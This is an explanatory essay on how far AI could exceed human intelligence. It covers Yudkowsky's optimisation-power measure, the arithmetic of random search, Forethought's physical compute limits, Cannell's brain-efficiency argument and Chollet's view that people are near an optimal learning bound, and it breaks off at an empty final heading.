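# Headroom above human intelligence: how much better than people an AI could optimise, and what might limit it

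## What it means to optimise better than a human

Headroom above human intelligence is the gap, on a given task, between the best human performance and the task's ceiling, which is the best performance any system could achieve, however intelligent. People who expect a future AI to outmanoeuvre humanity assume a lot of headroom on most of the tasks that matter, and people who expect AI to level off near the best human experts often assume very little. Both sides rely on these assumptions more often than they argue for them.

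A system at the far end of the scale is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Such a system would still face limits, because people already do some tasks as well as anything could, and there are other tasks that no mind could do well. Science, engineering, politics and war fall between these extremes, and nobody knows what the best possible performance in them looks like.

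### The exchange between Shapira and Stanley

In January 2025 Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts a podcast about the risk of human extinction from AI, asked Kenneth Stanley how much better than humans an AI could optimise. Stanley had led OpenAI's Open-Endedness team from 2020 to 2022, and before that had been a professor at the University of Central Florida and head of core AI research at Uber. He also co-wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues against using ambitious objectives as a guide. The discussion of headroom begins about eighty minutes into Shapira's recording, *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025).

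Stanley first said that there is some headroom, though he was not sure how much, and that a possible form of intelligence would dominate people as people dominate monkeys. Shapira asked whether such a mind would get its way by optimising better. Stanley did not accept this, and said its power would come from having mastered divergence, meaning creative exploration with no fixed destination. He gave no clear answer on whether it could explore and also optimise better than people do. He agreed that people optimise better than chimpanzees, but said that isn't what matters about people, and he denied that some AI would dominate us on optimisation power taken by itself. Asked whether people are then at or near the peak, he replied "We might be, but I don't know", and added that he did not picture optimisation power as an "infinite ladder".

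The flat "no" on whether AI will out-optimise us fits poorly with the "I don't know" on whether humans are at the peak. And if optimisation power rose between chimpanzees and people, the claim that it stops rising at people needs a reason. Stanley's reason is that no mind can foresee which discoveries will lead to which. But the answers also conflict partly because he and Shapira use "optimise" to mean different things.

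In an earlier debate, in October 2023 with the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope, Shapira described the capability that worries him as a search problem in which someone supplies a goal and the system returns actions likely to achieve it. He is interested in the results, not in how the system finds the actions. Stanley is talking about a method, in which the searcher picks a target, measures progress towards it and does whatever raises the measure. One can think poorly of that method and still expect some minds to get far better results than others, so a definition of optimisation that refers only to results is useful.

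### Optimisation power in bits

The definition that most of this debate relies on comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. It needs two ingredients: a ranking of outcomes from worst to best by the optimiser's own preferences, and some way of counting the outcomes that could have happened. Take the outcome the optimiser achieved. Count every possible outcome at least as good, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the share of the possibilities that the optimiser managed to land in, and a smaller share means a harder target. Yudkowsky then takes a logarithm, because the shares soon become absurdly small:

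optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,000 scores about 10 bits, and one in the best 1 in a million scores about 20. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, the best and the one achieved, are at least that good, which is a quarter of the total, so the score is 2 bits.

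The same case shows that a finite set of outcomes caps the score. The best of eight outcomes earns 3 bits, and no intelligence could earn more, because no outcome is better. In general, the cap is log₂ of the number of outcomes (if no two tie for best). Optimisation power therefore can't be unlimited on any task with a finite list of outcomes, however long the list.

A drawback is that the score depends on what one chooses to count. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses holds a perfect opponent to a draw. If one counts three results (win, draw, loss), two of the three are at least as good as a draw for that player, which gives 0.6 bits. If one counts the 255,168 different ways a game can run, about 49 per cent end in a draw or a win for the second player, so the same draw scores 1.04 bits. If one weights those games by how often two players choosing squares at random would produce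 them, the share is about 42 per cent and the score about 1.3 bits. With infinitely many outcomes, counting is impossible and one has to choose a weighting over them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that the natural choice is a default distribution, which describes what one would expect to happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

The amount of headroom depends a good deal on the choice of default. Yudkowsky points out that people tend not to count obvious solutions, even ones a chimpanzee or a snail would find very hard, because a human mind produces them without any feeling of effort. There are about 2 to the power 4,755 possible pages of 1,000 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space. On the usual rough estimate that English carries one bit of information per character, about 2 to the power 1,000 of them are passable English. If the default is random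 typing, a dull page of English scores some 3,750 bits, and the best page anyone could write adds at most another 1,000. If the default is a competent human typist, the dull page scores zero and all 1,000 bits are headroom. A claim such as "people are already three quarters of the way to the maximum" can therefore be true when measured from random typing and meaningless when measured from a competent typist.

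One commenter on the essay noted that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so a high score need not indicate intelligence. Another objected that the formula ignores the number of attempts and that the score mostly reflects the size of the problem. Both objections seem right, because the formula measures how small a target someone hit but not the resources and attempts used to hit it. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many domains and treats the raw number of bits as only one part of that. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, so the formula's use is to define what the argument is about.

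This measure settles much of the quarrel between Shapira and Stanley, because the formula contains nothing about method. If Stanley's exploring superintelligence cured diseases or won wars that people could not, it would score more bits than people on those outcomes, whether or not it worked by setting goals. To that extent, they disagree only about words. But the score also depends on when the outcomes are ranked. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence with odds of one in a billion, and anyone who declares afterwards that they wanted that sequence can claim 30 bits for it. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that the supposed preferences help to predict what happens next. An explorer who finds something marvellous and only then decides that it was worth finding does not easily pass that test. Stanley could therefore say that the most important human achievements barely register as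 optimisation. Shapira can still ask the narrower question of how much more likely a better mind is to reach a goal stated in advance.

### How far blind search can go

The simplest way to hit a small target is to try many things at random and keep the best. We can calculate exactly how well this works, and the result is a useful baseline for cleverer methods.

Suppose the quality of candidate solutions follows a bell curve, and a searcher draws N of them at random and tests each to learn its true quality. Quality is measured in standard deviations. About 16 per cent of candidates are more than one standard deviation above the average, and about 2 per cent are more than two. The best of the N draws falls, on average, in roughly the top 1/N of all candidates, so finding it counts as about log₂ N bits of optimisation.

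| Random draws | Approximate bits | Expected quality of the best draw, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 |

Going from 10 draws to 100 takes 90 more trials and raises the expected best result by one standard deviation. Going from 1,000 to a million takes 999,000 more and raises it by 1.7. Doubling the result of 100 draws, from 2.5 to 5.0, takes about two million draws. For large N, the expected best grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. The number of bits grows faster, by one for every doubling of the draws, but bits depend only on ranking and don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. A candidate found with twenty bits of optimisation, for example, is only about 1.5 times as good as one found with ten.

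This severity comes partly from the bell curve's thin tails. If quality instead doubled with every tenfold increase in rarity, a thousand times as many draws would multiply the best result by about eight. Blind search would then do much better, but each doubling of quality would still take ten times as many draws.

The dispute is about how much models and insight add to random trial, since everyone agrees that human inventors use them and that a superintelligence would too. Small changes to the calculation show how large the gain could be. If a searcher knows enough about the problem to draw from a bell curve with the same spread but an average three standard deviations higher, the expected best of ten draws is 4.5 standard deviations above the original average. A blind searcher would need about 200,000 draws to match that.

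Next, suppose the searcher cannot test every candidate and has to choose by forecast. If the forecasts have a correlation of r with true quality (where 1 is perfect foresight and 0 is none), and both follow bell curves, the expected quality of the chosen candidate is r times the figure in the table. It therefore rises in direct proportion to r, but only slowly with the number of candidates. With r at 0.5, choosing by forecast among a million candidates yields 2.4, slightly worse than testing 100 real ones. With r at 0.9, the same million yields 4.4.

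Shapira and Stanley disagree about whether a great enough mind in 1844 could have gone straight to the electronic computer. Shapira expects a superintelligence to forecast well even for distant inventions, while Stanley expects foresight to fail for any invention more than a few steps away, however good the mind.

Feedback can matter more than foresight, because a search that builds on its earlier results can far outperform a blind one without any great insight. The best of a thousand draws made all at once is expected to be 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the same thousand are split into ten rounds of 100, and each round starts from the winner of the one before, the expected total gain is about 25 standard deviations, on the generous assumption that the spread of candidates around each winner never shrinks. But cumulative search works only where an improvement in one round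 is also a step towards the final goal, and according to Stanley's theory of search, this is not the case for ambitious goals.

### Two ways for headroom to be small

A task can have little headroom because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Noughts and crosses is the standard case. A careful adult never loses, and against a perfect opponent no mind could do better than draw. A superintelligence would be no better off at that board than a bright ten-year-old. (Against a careless opponent there is a little room left, since a player who knows the other's habits can set traps.)

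A task can also have little headroom because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. For example, nobody can guess the toss of a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay ranked games by how much intelligence can affect the result, from fair roulette, where it has no effect, through blackjack, where it helps slightly, to chess and Go, where it matters most. Outside games, the most likely examples are chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors in the estimated starting state grow exponentially over time.

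Tasks easy enough for people to do perfectly and tasks too hard for anyone to do better look the same on a graph of human against ideal performance, but they call for different evidence. For an easy task, one can often prove that people have reached the limit by working through every line of play. For a hard task, the fact that everyone fails proves little, because better performance might be impossible or people might just lack the ability. The limit can also depend on what information people use. In roulette, players who look only at past results cannot predict where the ball will land. But around 1960 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a small wearable computer that timed the ball and the wheel, and with it they could predict the landing spot well enough to gain an edge over the house.

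A small headroom on each decision can still add up to a large advantage over many decisions. If people do no better than chance on a certain kind of even-money bet, and the best possible forecaster is right 51 per cent of the time, the headroom is one percentage point. Yet over 10,000 such bets of equal size, the forecaster has about a 98 per cent chance of finishing ahead. Anyone who finds a low ceiling on a single prediction would still need to show that the advantage does not add up.

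### From single tasks to intelligence in general

Headroom on a stated task is a fairly clean idea. Talk of headroom above human *intelligence* needs some way of adding tasks together. The best-known proposal is by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

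Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within that scale.

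Legg and Hutter's definition gives intelligence a maximum score, because the reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to a finite number. The definition doesn't show how far below that maximum people are, and nobody can calculate it, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. It also ignores computing time, so an agent that needs longer than the age of the universe to choose each action can still get the top score. This is one reason for Yudkowsky to insist on the word "efficient". The maximum a real machine could reach is lower, and it depends on how much computation the machine has.

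Bostrom described three ways a system might exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagined an emulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

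The best-of-N arithmetic applies differently to each of these forms. A million copies of a good researcher who work on the same problem without talking to each other are equivalent to a million draws, and the returns fall off as steeply as in the table. If the copies build on each other's results, they get something closer to the ten rounds. Speed allows more rounds in the same time, except where a round has to wait for events in the world. A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours would still have to wait for the bacteria to grow. Higher quality means a better starting curve or more accurate forecasts. Shapira and Stanley disagree mainly about quality. Someone could accept that no mind will ever have much better judgement than the best people and still expect machines to dominate us by speed and numbers.

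"Better than a human" can mean better than a single person, usually the best in the field, or better than the whole of civilisation, with its billions of people, its libraries and laboratories, and several thousand years of accumulated trial and error. Civilisation can do far more than any one person. It produces jet engines by the thousand, for example, which nobody could design and build alone from raw materials. An AI that beats every individual expert may therefore still fall well short of the world's experts combined. Evidence that machines have passed the best human player or programmer supports only the comparison with individuals.

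Writers on both sides switch between comparing AI with individual people and comparing it with humanity as a whole. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses individuals. Shapira set the higher bar when he asked Pope whether some possible algorithm, starting from inside a data centre, could outmanoeuvre the human race. Pope said that such an algorithm obviously exists among all possible algorithms, but he doubted that anyone could create it with the techniques available at the time. Stanley's remark about monkeys is ambiguous in the same way, since people dominate monkeys only when they have tools, language and other people to help them.

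### Four positions

Shapira and Yudkowsky hold that a mind much better than ours is possible, and that it could steer events towards its goals far more reliably than humanity can. Pope comes close to the view that human intelligence is already near its best form. He grants that much smarter systems are possible, but finds it unclear whether anything could *learn* vastly better than people do. Stanley holds that no mind can plan its way to a distant invention, because discovery depends on intermediate finds, or stepping stones, that rarely look like progress towards the goal, as Night Science's *Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley* summarises it. The remaining view is that the world itself sets the limit, because chaos, noise and problems too hard to compute put many outcomes beyond the control of any mind, however intelligent.

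## The case that there is a great deal of room above us

People who expect a lot of headroom point to how the human brain came about and to what computers can do that brains can't. They have no proof, but they think it would be a strange coincidence if ability ran out near the level of the best people. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, states this view briefly, and Yudkowsky (2013) argued for it at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. MIRI's slogan is that there "isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities", but it concludes only that AI is unlikely to get stuck for long at roughly the level of the best human scientists and engineers. That still allows for a ceiling somewhat higher up.

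### How evolution built the brain

Natural selection improves a species by keeping chance mutations that help. Yudkowsky uses two standard formulas from population genetics to show how slow this is. If a mutation gives its bearers a fraction s more offspring than average, it has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives 3 per cent more offspring therefore has a 94 per cent chance of disappearing, and needs about 875 generations to spread if it survives. At 25 years a generation, that is roughly 22,000 years, though many mutations can spread at once.

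Selection also has no foresight. If variant B helps only animals that already carry variant A, selection doesn't favour B until A is common, so complex machinery has to evolve one step at a time, and each step has to be an advantage when it appears. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times because few of the intermediate forms are useful. A human engineer can picture the whole wheel and then work out how to make it. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should find it easier than evolution did to improve a mind, and that they can reach designs evolution almost never would.

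Evolution has no foresight, but it can produce excellent designs if it has enough time. One of the few wheels in nature, part of the molecule that makes the cell's fuel (ATP synthase), is extremely efficient. So evolution's lack of foresight is a reason to expect poor design only in abilities it has had little time to improve. Abstract thought seems to be one of these. MIRI notes that people are very far from optimal at mental arithmetic, and Yudkowsky notes that most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though a crude estimate puts the brain at about 10^16 operations per second. We write software with brains that evolved mainly to outwit other people. By the same reasoning, there should be much less headroom in seeing or walking, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years.

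Biology also restricted what evolution could try. MIRI gives the example of the birth canal, which limited head size because it could only widen so far before interfering with walking upright. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, lists several more constraints: the brain's high energy use, slow nerve signals, the greater share of wiring that a larger brain needs, and the unreliable channels through which nerve cells pass electric charge. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, and Sotala sees no reason why the gains from intelligence should start to run out at exactly the level our biology allows.

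The birth canal is a weaker example than it looks, however. Yudkowsky points out that plenty of people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He concludes that selection for bigger brains has not been strong in the recent past. We can't tell why from skull measurements. Perhaps a slightly bigger brain no longer made people much cleverer, which would count against headroom, at least from size alone. Or perhaps being cleverer no longer led to more children, which wouldn't count against headroom.

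### The first species to build a civilisation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested thinking of people as the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, rather than the smartest possible one. Intelligence in our line rose by small steps, and our slightly less able ancestors lived for a very long time without building cities. The first species to cross a threshold in small steps will usually be only just over it. Once civilisation began, it developed too fast for evolution to keep up. The 10,000 years or so since farming spread are about 400 generations, less than half the time that the 3 per cent mutation above would need. Yudkowsky mentions molecular evidence that human genetic change sped up as much as a hundredfold after farming began, but much of that probably concerned traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat.

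The timing is less neat than this suggests. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. It started in several separate regions within a few thousand years, after the climate had warmed and become steadier. People seem to have had the brains for it much earlier but lacked the right conditions or enough accumulated knowledge. If so, we may be some way above the minimum.

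A more serious problem is that we can't infer the maximum level of intelligence from being near the minimum needed for civilisation. A child who has only just learned never to lose at noughts and crosses already plays perfectly, with no room to improve. So the fact that we were first does not show that there is a lot of room above us, and we need separate evidence for that.

Some of that evidence comes from differences between people. Sotala cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people identified between 1972 and 1997. Among those in the top 1 per cent of ability, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter had earned patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter. Patents were held by 19 per cent of a group selected at 1 in 10,000 for ability, and by about 1 per cent of the general population. Within the top 1 per cent,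 0.4 per cent of the lowest quarter had tenure at one of the top 50 American universities, compared with 3 per cent of the highest.

These figures don't level off, as they should if ability stopped mattering somewhere below the top. But tenure goes to whoever beats the other candidates, so small differences in ability could produce large differences in careers. The study also covers only abilities people already have. It is good evidence that the most able people haven't reached a limit on ability, but it can't show how far above them that limit is.

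### What a machine could change

MIRI says that a modern transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Neurons fire at most around a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, though billions of cells may work at each step, and computers don't have this limit. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. By his estimate, an ordinary processor from 2013 could run through a hundred times as many successive events in a day.

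These are speeds of components, though, and an artificial network may need an enormous number of them to do what a person would call having a thought. Yudkowsky himself expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, since the dominant species on the planet isn't the one with the fastest neurons. He also accepts that astronomers and particle physicists mostly wait for their instruments, so thinking faster would not help them much. On the other hand, he observes that most laboratories close at night, which they presumably wouldn't do if the equipment were the bottleneck. (Some of them leave an experiment running, so this isn't conclusive.)

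Memory is another advantage, since computers can store vastly more than brains. But Sotala warns that human working memory, the few things a person can keep in mind at once, differs from a computer's memory chips and may depend on how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. If so, adding chips would not improve a machine's working memory without better software.

The ability to copy knowledge and skill from one mind to another may be the clearest advantage, because people are so bad at it. Every physicist has to spend some twenty years learning what earlier physicists already knew. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and a group of strong young players coordinated them. They played far better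 than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. If the team could have copied its best member's skill into all the others, it would presumably have done better. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably.

Yudkowsky uses the same idea to argue that civilisation is a less formidable rival than it seems. Multiplying seven billion people by their neurons, connections and firing rates gives about 10^26 operations per second. But most people aren't scientists, scientists don't work around the clock, much of their effort repeats what others have done, and they can share ideas only through speech and writing. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity applies to a given scientific problem, though he doesn't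 estimate any of these losses. Humanity also has an advantage over a million copies of one mind, which would all share the same blind spots.

Finally, engineers can redesign a machine, but nobody can rewrite the brain's basic algorithms or plug in a second brain. MIRI says that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. Yudkowsky talks of "visible headroom" because he can name useful mental features that humans lack, such as the ability to run long calculations without error or to build new ways of representing an unfamiliar problem.

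### Sotala's account of expertise

These advantages would matter only if they helped a machine make better decisions. Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions best further one's goals. So he looks at how human experts do this and asks where a machine could do it better.

Sotala uses an account from the psychology of expertise in which experts rely on two abilities, pattern recognition and mental simulation. Through pattern recognition, a firefighter who sees a typical garage fire knows what kind of fire it is, what will probably happen next and what to do, without comparing options. Sotala retells the case of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed just after they left, because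 the fire was in the basement. Experts use mental simulation when a situation is unfamiliar. A firefighter deciding how to lift someone to safety may imagine attaching the harness in different places and picture what the strain would do.

The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations are small, usually involving about three causes and six steps. Sotala describes a professor who forecast fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert people could name only two variables and didn't simulate anything. The professor's main error was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he overestimated the government's willingness to close unproductive factories. A larger model could have included this political factor too. Sotala thinks a machine could run simulations with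 far more variables, write down their rules explicitly so that it could correct them later, and follow several lines of enquiry at once.

His main evidence for the benefits of better simulation comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events. The project scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (confidently wrong), with 0.5 for answering fifty-fifty every time. After the first year its best forecasters, the "superforecasters", averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37. Those are the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the right answer a probability of about 65 per cent and 57 per cent respectively. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

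This shows that most people forecast well below the level of the best people, but not how much room there is above the best. Sotala also says that the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that considering a few more factors improves forecasts a lot. But it could also mean that they did better because they judged the evidence better, in which case a simulation with thousands of variables might add less than he hopes.

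Sotala's case that AI could surpass people at pattern recognition is more straightforward. Software can already predict someone's personality from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends can. A field that looks unpredictable may also become predictable to someone with better tools or theories. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters reliable signs to look for.

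Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, since looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, and that no AI could make one plan that covers every contingency. He thinks it would not need one, because an expert chess player can't plan a whole game in advance either and still beats a novice by responding better at each turn. In his 2016 draft, he concluded that the limits of prediction put hardly any meaningful upper bound on AI in practice. In the abstract of the manuscript that *Physica Scripta* later accepted, he leaves out this conclusion and claims only that AI could "substantially improve on human intelligence". That is about as much as his evidence supports, since none of it measures how quickly the gains shrink as prediction gets harder.

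### People with every favourable gene

Genetics offers a rough way to estimate how much higher intelligence could go without changing the basic design of the brain. The physicist Stephen Hsu made this argument in a 2014 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and everyone carries a mixture of favourable and unfavourable ones. Suppose there are 10,000 and each is like a fair coin flip. The average person then has 5,000 favourable variants, and the standard deviation is 50 (half the square root of 10,000). Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is well over 1,000 points.

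One objection is that genetic effects which add up within the normal range may not keep adding up so far outside it. Height also depends on thousands of variants, and the same calculation implies that a person with every variant that increases height would be about seven metres taller than average. No human skeleton could support that. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ tests only rank people against each other.

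But Hsu needs only a small part of his 100 standard deviations. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and if ability follows a bell curve, the most able of them was about 6.7 standard deviations above average. Someone could therefore exceed them all if the genetic effects kept adding up for only about 7 per cent of the way. Breeders have pushed the oil content of maize and the growth of chickens well beyond the range of the plants and birds they started with, though fast-growing chickens often have bad legs and weak hearts. So it seems likely that even a human-type brain could be better than the best so far, but the genetics doesn't show how much more such a person could achieve.

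### How much computation physics allows

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most ambitious attempt to quantify the room above us. Forethought calls it a rough research note and reports having less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note measures the remaining room in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

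The calculation for chips starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Current chip technology seems to allow only about two of these. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

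| Source of gain | Room, in orders of magnitude | How Forethought gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (9 to 15) | 5 to match human learning, then 4 to 10 for improving on it |
| Chip efficiency | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises the total 3,000-fold |
| Chip production with the Sun's whole output | about 14 | a further billionfold increase in energy |

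Software accounts for about half of the total on Earth, and it is the least certain entry. Forethought assumes that a person uses about 10^24 operations for a lifetime's learning, and that training GPT-6 would use 10^29. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, AI training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. The other four to ten orders of magnitude come from a judgement that better data and algorithms could greatly improve on human learning.

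The figure of 10^29 operations for GPT-6 assumes that the jump from GPT-4 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This now looks too high. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 200 times less. The energy required also makes the figure look too high. At 10^13 operations per joule, 10^29 operations would take a gigawatt of power for nearly four months if the chips always ran at their peak rate, and almost a year at a third of that rate, which is more typical. OpenAI began releasing a GPT-6 model in September 2026, and it is unlikely to have used that much computation to train it. If the true figure was 10^27 or 10^28, the software estimate falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 10 or 11. This correction is small compared with the range of six orders of magnitude that Forethought already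 allows.

### Whether the brain is already efficient

Jacob Cannell disputes that physics leaves so much room above the brain. He argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is close to the practical limits for a learning machine. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* summarises his claim as being that no physical device could beat the brain on speed, energy efficiency or memory bandwidth without doing worse on another of the three.

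This conflicts sharply with the calculations above. Forethought's estimate of 10^24 operations in a lifetime is about 10^15 per second over thirty years. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would perform about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That would make it only about five times as efficient as today's chips and nearly six orders of magnitude less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Yudkowsky also put the gap to the limit at about six orders of magnitude.

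*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes Cannell's reply that this misdescribes what a synapse does. A synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) performs something like a multiplication and an addition with continuous quantities, which in his view needs orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch. He adds that most of the energy is used to move signals along wires, and that erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy. That factor alone would cut Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude for chips to about 4.8.

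*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's analysis of the brain's energy efficiency. One objection is that although holding a bit securely takes energy, a well-designed device can in principle recover most of it. Cannell cites several physicists to support his view that more of the energy is lost. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a practical limit, since a device that wastes almost no energy usually has to work very slowly.

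Even if Cannell is right about energy, a machine can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, and it can have cooling systems that wouldn't fit in a skull. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant calculated that all the world's power, about five terawatts, would run "only" 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each. That would severely limit the number of such machines, but 250 million tireless experts would still be a huge addition to the world's researchers.

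Cannell's argument also leaves out software. *Brain Efficiency* lists how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks as one measure of efficiency, but says it doesn't directly address that measure. Cannell was mainly concerned with how quickly AI could pull ahead after matching the brain, and a commenter objected that this depends first on finding algorithms as capable as the brain's. Machines with identical chips can differ enormously in what they can do, so even if the brain's hardware is nearly perfect, there is still a lot of headroom in science if the brain's methods for doing science are poor.

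### From computation to ability

Even if all of Forethought's estimates are correct, they don't show how much better a machine could be at anything, because the returns depend on how the machine uses the computation. For example, if a blind search starts with a million draws, multiplying that number by a trillion, the full software estimate, raises the expected best result only from 4.9 standard deviations above average to about 8.8. Yudkowsky describes a similar possibility, an "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power.

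He doesn't expect this to happen, partly because it didn't happen in human evolution. Our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so whatever separates us did not need a hundredfold increase in hardware. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than anyone else's. Both facts suggest that better methods can bring large gains without much more computation, which makes the physical limits a poor guide to headroom. If von Neumann outperformed his colleagues with about the same amount of hardware, we could not have found the difference by counting operations, and we can't use that count to work out how much further better methods could go.

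Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that there's no known reason why building better minds should become sharply harder just past the human level. Evolution was not aiming at that level, and our position on the scale is an accident of history. This is a reasonable starting assumption without other evidence, and it puts the burden on anyone who thinks people are already near the top to explain what is special about the human level.

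## The case that human intelligence is already close to its best form

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, thinks there is a limit to how efficiently anything can learn, and that clever people are already close to it. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks people can already understand anything that any mind could. Both accept that machines could think much faster and remember far more than people, but they don't regard that as a better kind of intelligence.

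### Chollet's conversion ratio

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet distinguished intelligence from skill because developers can give a system skill through enough training data or hand-written knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can infer that they are intelligent. We can't infer the same about a program built to play chess.

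In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The value is how much we care about the task. Priors are what the system knows about the task before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and increases the further the learner has to go beyond its training examples and initial knowledge. If the simplest program that handles the examples also handles the test, the difficulty is 0, so a system gets no credit for memorising.

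Suppose the shortest program that plays some game well is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 200 relevant bits. One reaches the required skill after taking in another 300 bits, and the other after another 800. If generalisation is equally difficult for both, the first learner scores twice as high, because it used 500 bits in total, or 0.5 of the program's length, while the second used 1,000 bits, or all of it.

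In 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound, and wrote that machines might one day generalise better than people or across a wider range of tasks. He now thinks there is little room left for improvement. In March 2026 posts quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He wrote that improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and once the ball is nearly round, further work achieves little. He granted that smart people "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet" and that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get these advantages from tools.

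The earlier and later statements are compatible, because evidence can support a limit that nobody had reason to assume in advance. But Chollet then needs evidence of how far people are from the optimum, and he must first say what the optimum is.

### The best possible learner

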